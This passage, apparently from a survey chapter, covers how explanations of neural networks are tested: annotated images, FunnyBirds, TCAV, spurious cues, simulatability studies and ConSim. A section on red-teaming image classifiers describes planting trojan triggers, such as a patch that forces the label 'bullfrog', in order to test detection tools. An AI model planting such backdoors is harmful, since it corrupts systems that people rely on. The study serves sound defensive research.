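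*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) replaces the general claim with two conditions that researchers can check. The explanation must predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered those changes. The three-feature network does badly by this standard because its explanation predicts the effect of zeroing a weight, which never happened in training, but not the effect of a missing salary, which is common among real applicants.

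Hard concept bottlenecks come closest to being faithful by construction, since their final step receives only yes or no for each concept. On PartImageNet, this restriction lowered their accuracy by more than 60 percentage points, and the step that decides whether a concept is present is still an ordinary, unexplained network. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) applied several measures of faithfulness to self-explaining networks for graphs (data made of linked points, such as molecules) and found limitations in both the networks and the measures. Generated sentences have the weakest claim to being faithful by construction, because no sum connects the words to the score.

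## Testing explanations against a known answer

Explanations are hard to score because researchers have no agreed correct one to compare them with. The full printout that Gilpin and colleagues describe is too long to use, and there is no agreed way to reduce it to one summary. Even the lending model has several defensible summaries. For the applicant with a salary (a), a guarantor (b) and an account (c), these summaries include the rule "approve if a or b" and the salience maps (0, 0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Researchers therefore compare explanations with a substitute for the correct one, and what a good score means depends on the substitute.

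### Four substitutes for a right answer

| Substitute | Example with a lending network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | loan officers mark the features they consider relevant | they measure plausibility, since the network may use other features |
| The rule that generated the data | a researcher invents applicants who repay if they have a salary or a guarantor, and trains a network on them | the network may learn a different rule |
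| Measured effects of interventions | a researcher removes the salary and records the change in the score | the effect depends on what else changes at the same time |
| A planted fault | a researcher stamps some applications and labels them all "approve", so that the network learns to approve the stamp | the rest of the network's behaviour remains unknown |

These substitutes can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose that guarantors and accounts always occur together in the invented records. A network could learn "approve if a or c" and make no mistakes. For an applicant with a guarantor and an account but no salary, the guarantor would be the reason for approval according to both the loan officers and the original rule. But removing the guarantor doesn't affect this network's decision, while removing the account turns an approval into a refusal. An explanation that names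 the account is right about the network but would fail against the first two substitutes.

### Annotated images

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight annotated image datasets for testing salience maps. In five, people had marked the relevant regions, such as lung nodules in CT scans and forbidden items in security X-rays. The other three cover pets, actions and everyday objects, and use the outline of the foreground in place of human annotation.

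They compared each map with the annotation in two ways. For the overlap score, they turned the map into a yes/no mask B and divided the area it shares with the annotated region A by the total area the two cover, |B ∩ A| ÷ |B ∪ A|. The pointing game measures how often the map's highest point falls inside the annotated region. They also calculated the insertion area, which tests the map against the network instead of the annotation. The table gives the results for a network that classifies scenes as natural or urban.

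| Method | Overlap | Pointing game | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.366 | 0.478 | 0.691 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.536 | 0.281 | 0.511 |
| Occlusion | 0.381 | 0.460 | 0.678 |
| RISE | 0.543 | 0.362 | 0.923 |

Integrated Gradients is nearly the best of these four methods on overlap but the worst on the other two scores. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the network's answers, is far ahead on insertion, but the insertion score comes from the paper that introduced RISE, which is a reason for some caution. Across the six methods and two networks in the main comparison, the correlation between overlap and insertion ranged from 0.24 to 0.83, so a good match with the annotations is an unreliable sign of faithfulness.

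Comparing maps with foreground outlines can also penalise faithful maps. The outline of a cat covers the whole animal, but a network might recognise the breed from its ears alone. A faithful map would then mark only the ears and get a low overlap score. Annotations are more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a network and its maps together point to the tumour, but the hospital can't tell from a low score whether the network or the map is at fault.

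### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided annotations by generating images of artificial birds that they could change cleanly. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 sets of feet, 9 tails and 6 sets of wings, which give 2,592 possible birds, and randomly picked 50 as species. A program attaches the five parts to a neutral body and adds random background objects, lighting and viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

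Hesse and colleagues removed zero to five parts at random from the birds in half of the training images, to avoid the unnatural inputs that blacking out patches creates. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of those species counted as equally correct labels. A bird without a beak is therefore an ordinary input for these networks, so a change in the score reflects the missing beak.

The benchmark has six tests of explanations:

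| Test | What it measures | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | overlap between the named parts and the closest set of parts that is enough to identify the species | completeness |
| Preservation check | how often the answer stays the same when only the named parts remain | completeness |
| Deletion check | how often the answer changes when the named parts are gone | completeness |
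| Distractibility | the share of unimportant parts and background objects that the explanation leaves out | completeness |
| Single deletion | rank correlation between each part's importance and the fall in the score without it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | correctness |
| Target sensitivity | how often the explanation for a species favours that species' parts over another's | contrastivity |

Only the first test relies on the rule that generated the data, while the other five rely on interventions. The first test assumes that a network with almost perfect accuracy must use at least one sufficient set of parts, and it excludes images the network gets wrong. The preservation and deletion checks are the class versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, without the unnatural inputs. Distractibility penalises explanations that include every part, which would otherwise score well on completeness.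 It counts a part as unimportant if removing it lowers the score by less than 5%.

### Turning explanations into parts

A heatmap and a set of prototypes have different forms, so the tests cannot use them directly. Hesse and colleagues convert each explanation with two "interface functions". One scores the importance of every part of the bird, and the other lists the important parts. The researcher has to define both for each kind of explanation.

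| Explanation | Importance of a part | When a part counts as important |
|---|---|---|
| Salience map or attention map | sum of the map's values over the part | it has more than t% of the map's total |
| LIME, treated as a yes/no mask | undefined | the mask covers at least t% of it |
| Prototypes | for each prototype whose box covers the part, similarity times the prototype's weight for the class, added up | the boxes cover at least t% of it |

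Suppose a salience map puts 60% of its total on a bird's beak, 30% on its tail and 10% on its feet. With a threshold t of 20%, the beak and the tail count as important. The single deletion test checks whether removing the beak lowers the score most. Hesse and colleagues set t separately for each method, to give the best balance between naming too few parts and naming too many.

The table shows eleven of the 24 tested combinations of network and explanation method. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are conventional image networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which uses attention. The last four rows are self-explaining networks.

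| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | LIME | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
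| ViT-B/16 | Attention rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |
| BagNet | built in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos network | built in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | built in | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ProtoPNet | built in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet has the highest mean. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, which Hesse and colleagues suggest makes it easier to explain with a heatmap. Small differences in the table are not very informative, because one method's mean changed by up to 0.039 when the team retrained the network.

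Correctness was the weak point for every method. The best result, 0.79 for RISE on the vision transformer, corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. ProtoPNet's 0.24 corresponds to −0.52, so the parts it rated as more important tended to matter less. ProtoPNet also did poorly in a separate check, where only 510 of 1,000 matched patches touched the same part of the bird as their prototype. About 26% touched no part, and 18.5% contained four or five parts, too many to direct a person to one feature.

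LIME and attention rollout have zeros because the test could not be applied to them. Attention rollout produces the same map for every class, and LIME has no importance scores under this conversion, although its linear model contains a weight for each patch. LIME was tested only for completeness, where it scored the same as Grad-CAM on VGG16.

Hesse and colleagues warn that comparing different types of explanation is "not absolutely fair" and calls for caution, since there may be no single correct way to convert each type. They also doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods. They put "ground truth" in quotation marks because the single deletion test treats a network as if it handled each part separately. If a network can recognise a species from either its tail or its wings, removing one of them may barely change the network's score for that species, just as removing only the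 salary doesn't change the decision for an applicant who also has a guarantor. A map that correctly marks both parts could then be rated lower.

### Captions of varying reliability

FunnyBirds does not test representation explanations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* tested these with captions. To find a direction for a concept such as "striped", an analyst records the activity of one layer for striped pictures and for random ones, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector v points at right angles to the boundary between them. The sensitivity of a class to the concept for one image x is

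S(x) = ∇h(x)·v

where h is the score for the class, calculated from that layer's activity. S is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The concept's score for the class, called TCAV, is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some vector, so the analyst repeats the training, typically 500 times, and rejects concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

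The researchers used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on it. In one dataset the caption always named the right class, and in the others each caption had a set probability of being replaced by a random word. They trained four networks on datasets with different amounts of this noise. They measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, since a network that depends on captions should do badly without them.

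All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption when they classified cabs, even the one whose captions were always right. That network could have scored perfectly by using the caption alone, so the rule that generated the data would have been a poor answer key for testing explanations. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became noisier. The concept scores closely followed both patterns.

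Fifty people recruited online then judged salience maps of networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison puts the maps at a disadvantage, because the crowd workers had to interpret them by eye while the researchers read the concept scores as numbers. The researchers also knew to test for captions, whereas an engineer looking for an unexpected fault would not know which concept to test.

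### Cues that nobody has warned the user about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, removed the advantage. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a misleading cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

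They used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare salience maps. It is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. These are the results for hand X-rays with the tag:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
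| Normal network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the maps mark the tag when a network relies on it. But the last row is nearly as high, so the maps also tend to mark the tag when the network ignores it, and a marked tag is therefore weak evidence that the network is faulty. The middle row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so for three of the methods the faulty network's maps looked different from the normal network's. But a user normally has only one network and can't make this comparison, and a map of an untagged image has no tag to mark.

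Concept vectors revealed the tag and the stripes when the team tested for those concepts, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. They did not reveal the blur even when the team tested for it. When the team tested only medical concepts, faulty and normal networks looked alike. The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Images with the cue ranked higher for faulty networks than for normal ones, but a user would have to know which cue to look for.

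Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For faulty networks, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation. Each of the three explanations lowered it to 3 among people who had not been warned about misleading cues, which indicates doubt but not rejection. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only for people who saw concept scores.

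Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that these measures use different units for different kinds of explanation. They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes and generated explanations from each network. The classifier learned to tell which explanations came from faulty networks, using 70 networks of each type. The score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining networks, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

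| Images and cue | Integrated Gradients | Influential training images | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, small square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes, small square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All three columns use the same unit, which is rare in this field. The best kind of explanation depends on the images. On the 3D shapes, the classifier recognised faulty networks almost perfectly from salience maps, even maps of images that had no cue and belonged to unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

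They conclude that explanations contain more information about faults than people can use. This is compatible with Adebayo's result, since that study measured what people learned from explanations and this one measured the information in them. But an explanation can score well whether or not anyone can read that information. With a strong enough classifier, even a printout of every parameter might do very well. The cue was also "unknown" only in a limited sense, because the classifier had been trained on 70 faulty networks with that same cue.

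### Planted trojans

A trojan is a planted fault that links a trigger to a wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, applied to the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects that already appeared in some training pictures. For these, the team changed only the labels, for example relabelling pictures containing a fork as "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82–100% of new images, and the ordinary objects on 31–43%.

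The team first gave 16 salience methods images that contained a patch, and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. The test favored the methods, because someone looking for an unknown fault would not have a picture of the trigger.

They then tested nine feature synthesis tools, which need no such picture. These tools generate images that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the images will resemble the trigger. In surveys with 1,000 participants, people used the generated images to try to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best tools did much better than guessing, but none helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked in general for style triggers. Images designed to excite individual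 internal neurons were less helpful than images designed to excite the output for the wrong answer.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than salience methods. The tools do need less, but it is less certain that they do more, because the team scored salience maps by their correlation with the patch's position and synthesis tools by people's answers to a quiz. Nobody measured how often people could name the trigger from a salience map.

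### Counterfactual texts for language models

Intervening on text is harder than removing a beak, because changing one fact about a person usually means rewriting several sentences. For an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, paid workers rewrote restaurant reviews. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates the rewritten texts from a causal model, a set of equations for how some facts affect others. The equations set a person's characteristics, and GPT-4o writes a text from them, using a fixed template and set of background details. To produce the counterfactual, the team changes one characteristic, recalculates everything that depends on it and has GPT-4o write the text again with all random choices unchanged.

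The three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. The reference effect is f(x′) − f(x), where f(x) is a model's output for the original text and f(x′) is its output for the counterfactual. Toker and colleagues compared explanations with this effect in two ways. The error distance measures how far an explanation's estimate is from the reference effect. Order-faithfulness is how often the explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes, and random answers would be right roughly half the time.

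| Method | Error distance (low is good) | Order-faithfulness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching methods find an existing text that is similar to the original but has the changed characteristic, and compare the model's outputs for the two. They did best on LIBERTy, but counterfactuals written by a language model had done better on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which were CEBaB's answer key. Matching methods may have had a similar advantage on LIBERTy, because they draw their texts from the same generator as its answer key. Each answer key could therefore favour the methods that most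 resemble the way it was made, as Guidotti's known rules favoured decision trees.

The reference effect also includes indirect effects. In the job dataset, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can change both in the new text. A hiring model that ignored gender could therefore still show an "effect of gender". The lending model gives a simpler example, in which an applicant opened an account to receive a salary. Removing only the salary lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.4, while removing both the salary and the account lowers it to 0. The score of 0.4 is the right one for checking whether the model uses the salary directly, and the score of 0 is the right one for predicting what happens to someone who loses a job.

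### From planted faults to ordinary networks

Planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults may therefore be much easier to find than faults a network learns by accident. Their participants also knew a trigger existed and were given a list of eight options that included it. A tool that succeeds under these conditions could still fail on an ordinary network, which may have many weak faults that nobody has listed.

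Easy tests can still rule methods out. If a salience method cannot mark a bright patch that changes the network's answer almost every time, an engineer has little reason to trust it with subtler faults. Casper and colleagues are cautious even about failures, since their results come from only twelve trojans and may depend on the survey's design. Their caution is reasonable for a single poor score, but less persuasive when separate studies with different cues and networks find similar weaknesses in salience maps, as the caption, hospital tag and trojan experiments did.

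Hesse and colleagues similarly defend artificial images, arguing that they remain useful as long as methods have trouble explaining networks trained on them. Adding realistic backgrounds and textures hardly changed the results, because the networks learned to ignore them. Their findings about ProtoPNet also agree with an earlier study of people looking at natural images. But they recommend testing on real photographs as well.

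Explanations could also be tested on a network whose whole mechanism is known, rather than just one fault. Casper and colleagues suggest reverse-engineering as a task for future benchmarks and cite Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Explanations of the network's internal units could then be checked against the program. But a compiled network may organise its calculations much more neatly than a trained one, so the results would be harder to generalise to ordinary networks than those from single-fault tests.

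A bank could reduce the gap by planting a fault in copies of its own network. To test whether salience maps would expose a reliance on one branch's stamp, it could train several copies, varying how reliably the stamp predicts approval, as in the caption experiment, and then measure how much each copy actually depends on the stamp. The bank would also need copies without the fault, since a method that always marks stamps would appear to succeed on every faulty copy. The results would show how strong the reliance has to be before the maps reveal it, for that kind of fault in that kind of network.

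## Testing whether an explanation helps someone predict the network

Planting a fault shows whether an explanation can reveal one behaviour that the researcher chose in advance. Many users need to know more broadly what the network will do with new inputs. Simulatability measures how well someone given the explanation can predict the network's outputs on those inputs. Researchers score the person's predictions instead of the explanation, so the explanation can be a rule, a map, a sentence or anything else a person can study.

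### How a simulatability test works

In the basic design, two groups of people study the same inputs and the network's outputs for them. One group also sees explanations. The researcher then removes the explanations and asks everyone to predict the network's outputs for new inputs. A prediction is right if it matches the network, even when the network is wrong. The result is a difference:

gain = accuracy of the group with explanations − accuracy of the group without

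Suppose readers see three of the lending model's decisions. The model approved an applicant with a salary and an account, approved one with a guarantor and an account, and declined one with none of these. The readers then predict the other five decisions.

| What the reader sees with the three decisions | A conclusion that fits them | Right out of five |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | the model approves anyone with an account | 1 |
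| two rules: "salary and account, approve" and "guarantor and account, approve" | applicants need an account and one of the other two | 2 |
| occlusion maps: 0.6 for the salary or guarantor, 0.4 for the account | any feature with a positive number is enough | 4 |
| the same maps | the numbers add up, and a total above 0.5 is enough | 5 |
| two sentences: "approved because of the salary" and "approved because of the guarantor" | either one is enough | 5 |

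The rules, maps and sentences now have scores in the same unit, which fidelity and deletion curves could not provide. The two rules are never wrong, but together they add only one correct prediction.

The group without explanations is essential because people can predict well for other reasons. A lucky reader might guess the true policy from the three decisions alone and get all five predictions right. Someone who predicted approval every time would get four right. A researcher who tested only people who had seen explanations would wrongly credit the explanations with the effects of luck, common sense and the examples.

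Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two forms of the test, which they take from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and usually an explanation, and predict the output for an altered version of that input. Hase and Bansal kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability, which reveals the output. They used equal numbers of inputs that the network got right and wrong, so that people could not succeed by giving the true label. They also required a prediction for every input, since a rule that applies to very few inputs would look excellent if people could skip the rest.

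### Trust, preference and joint decisions

Simulatability is easy to confuse with trust and preference, which researchers also ask people about. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a classifier before and after seeing its explanations. But people can trust a network they predict badly, and being able to predict it well can be the reason they distrust it. Asking which explanation people prefer mostly measures plausibility.

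Predicting a network's output is also different from performing well on a task with its help. A loan officer who can predict every decision the network makes may not know which of its approvals will end in default. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, give the example of a social media reader who might find the explanation attached to a misleading claim plausible and faithful, but still share the claim.

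### Experiments with people

Hase and Bansal compared several kinds of explanation on two networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. Each student first made predictions without explanations, then made the same predictions again with one kind of explanation. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns regroup the same predictions by type of test.

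| Method | What it shows | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | weights of a local linear proxy | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | a rule | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype network | the most similar stored example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | steps to an input with the opposite output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
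| All four together | all of the above | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and prototypes in counterfactual tests. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the study could have missed moderate effects. One significant result could also easily be luck, given twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold. The prototype explanations came from a network modified to include a prototype layer, so the prototype row reflects a slightly different network as well as a different explanation.

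One of the film reviews shows how a correct rule can fail to help. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made this output very likely. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so it could not help people predict that the output would become negative. Across all the methods, people who had seen explanations made 13 predictions about this review, and only 7 were right.

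The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME and the combined explanations got the highest ratings, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that people who make the same predictions twice may improve through practice. They assigned each person to a single condition. They also tested far more people, though with only one kind of explanation, recruiting 1,150 online and analysing results from 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images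 without explanations.

In the first of three tasks, the network told huskies from wolves using the background. In the second, the network sorted leaves from two plant families that beginners cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues divided people's accuracy in predicting the network with explanations by accuracy without them, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

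| Shown with the examples | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The top row is a check on whether people pay more attention just because an image comes with a map, and apparently they do not. Grad-CAM raised accuracy on huskies and wolves from about 62% to 82%, but no method helped with the foxes. The plain gradient map was among the least useful methods for the wolves but among the most useful for the leaves. Methods that scored higher on the deletion test did not help people more and, if anything, tended to help slightly less.

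Colin and colleagues suggest that a salience map shows which parts of an image influenced the network, but not which features of those parts mattered. For example, a map can mark a fox's ears without showing whether the network relied on their width or their pointed shape. They found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is a correlation across only three tasks, but their suggestion would explain why more faithful maps do not always help.

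Dividing by the baseline also makes these scores hard to compare with Hase and Bansal's. Improvements from 50% to 60% and from 80% to 90% are both gains of 10 points, but their ratios are 1.20 and 1.13. Even researchers who agree on what to measure can therefore publish figures on different scales.

Those two studies are several years old and used networks that are small by current standards. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own answers to yes/no questions. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of the questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

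The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. Some explanations misled them. One participant first predicted correctly, then read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and switched to a wrong prediction. The study was small and GPT-4 is an old model, but the large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy is worrying for anyone who relies on such explanations.

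### Language models as readers

Schlegel and colleagues point out that tests with people cannot be automated and are hard to scale and repeat, so they lack the features that make benchmarks popular. Every new method needs another round of participants. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one simple task with online workers costs about $50. The cost would be much higher with doctors as participants, or for thousands of combinations of methods and networks. Many researchers now give the explanations to a language model instead and score its predictions.

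Hong and Roth (2026) used this approach in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* to compare salience methods with written reasons. Three open language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the original answer. Hong and Roth put the salience results into words by inserting the most influential parts of the passage into a fixed sentence. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions across the three models.

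| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A sentence together with influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential parts rewritten as fluent text | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The salience method was the same for sentences and words, so the difference between a large gain and none came from the unit it marked. Making the text more fluent did not help either. A low score can therefore result from how researchers present an explanation, even if the information behind it is good.

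The step-by-step reasoning has the best score, but much of its benefit did not depend on which model it came from. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning, the gain was 24.0 points for predicting Llama and still averaged 18.2 for predicting the other two models. The reasoning contained facts about the passage that would help anyone answer the questions. Only about six of the 24 points seem specific to Llama.

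In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that models' explanations of their own answers improved other models' predictions of what those models would do by 3.8 to 10.8 points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion held with different predicting models, and with chains of thought in place of the explanations written for users.

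People may not benefit from explanations as much as language models do. In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the judges could mark an answer as impossible to infer, and explanations may have led them to guess more often. But on the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with around 50% for random guessing.

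### ConSim and its replication

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to test concept-based explanations of a network's representations. The networks were text classifiers, including one that sorted short biographies by profession. Concept-based methods split a layer's activity into directions, and *ConSim* described each direction by the five words that activated it most.

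The test has three phases. The reader model first gets a description of the task, which may include the concepts that matter most for each class. It then studies example texts with the network's outputs, and sometimes the concepts behind each output. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without seeing explanations for them. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 settings of this test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Scores from different datasets are not comparable, so they treated each setting's ranking of the methods as a vote and counted how many rivals each method beat.

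Non-negative matrix factorisation came first. It describes a layer's activity as a sum of parts that can add but not cancel. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently. Two standard ways of compressing data, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation at all. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings on a smaller set of tests. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

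They detected no clear gain from explanations when the reader could see the real class names. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. When they replaced names like "Surgeon" with labels like "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) broadly reproduced the original ranking, then extended the test to salience maps and written reasons, with four reader models and six datasets. As in ConSim, the network had misclassified half of the selected texts.

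Because of this balance, a reader who always gives the true label scores 0.5. For example, if a test has ten texts that the network got right and ten that it got wrong, this reader matches the network only on the first ten. To score 0.7, a reader needs 14 matches. At most ten can come from the texts that the network got right, so the reader must predict at least four of the network's ten mistakes.

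Readers given only the task and the class names, with no explanations or network outputs, scored above 0.7 on several datasets and reproduced at least 40% of the network's mistakes. This is probably because the same texts, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's, mislead both models. On IMDb film reviews, the readers nearly always gave the true label, and their agreement with the network stayed close to 0.5. In both cases, they seem to have been solving the task themselves, so their score depended on how similar their mistakes were to the network's.

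Explanations added little to the readers' scores. Concepts raised the scores of three of the four readers by about one to three points over the matching test without explanations. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. Salience maps gave a significant gain for only one reader, and written reasons gave no reader a significant gain. Explicitly telling a reader to imitate another classifier generally lowered its score.

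The content of the concepts hardly seemed to matter either. For "dentist", a sparse autoencoder produced a concept with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", which counted in favour of the class. SVD's concept had words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against it. Both methods averaged a score of 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

Hiding the class names was supposed to stop the reader from classifying the texts itself. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation, a "classes-as-concepts" baseline in which each concept is just the name of a class, so the explanation for the output "surgeon" is "surgeon". When the class names were visible, this baseline scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation. When they were hidden, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method, because the reader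 could see that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and classify the texts itself again. A method can therefore get the top score in this version of the test by revealing the labels, even if it reveals nothing about how the network works.

The readers in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. But GPT-4o-mini had shown no clear gain either when names were visible. The replication's largest gains came from an emotion dataset with classes like anger and annoyance, where the reader could not easily guess the true label.

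Poché and colleagues therefore recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, several reader models, and a baseline that reveals only the labels. They also suggest including more of the network's mistakes. If the network misclassifies 16 of 20 test texts, a reader who always gives the true label scores only 0.2, which leaves more room for an explanation to help. This is good advice for tests with people too, since they can also use what they already know, such as what a dentist does, to guess the true label.

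### Predicting what an agent will do

The same idea applies to systems that act over time. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark from Crafter, a game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three networks to play it with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking. General knowledge of the game has limited use for predicting what a network will do, because the three can act differently in the same situation.

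The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a player, a game state and a question, such as why the player made a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each prediction names a change to the game state and the action the explanation implies the player will take. The benchmark makes the change, runs the player in the new state and checks whether it takes the predicted action. An explanation's score is the share of predictions that are correct.

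| Source of the explanation | Predictions that came true | Rated informativeness |
|---|---|---|
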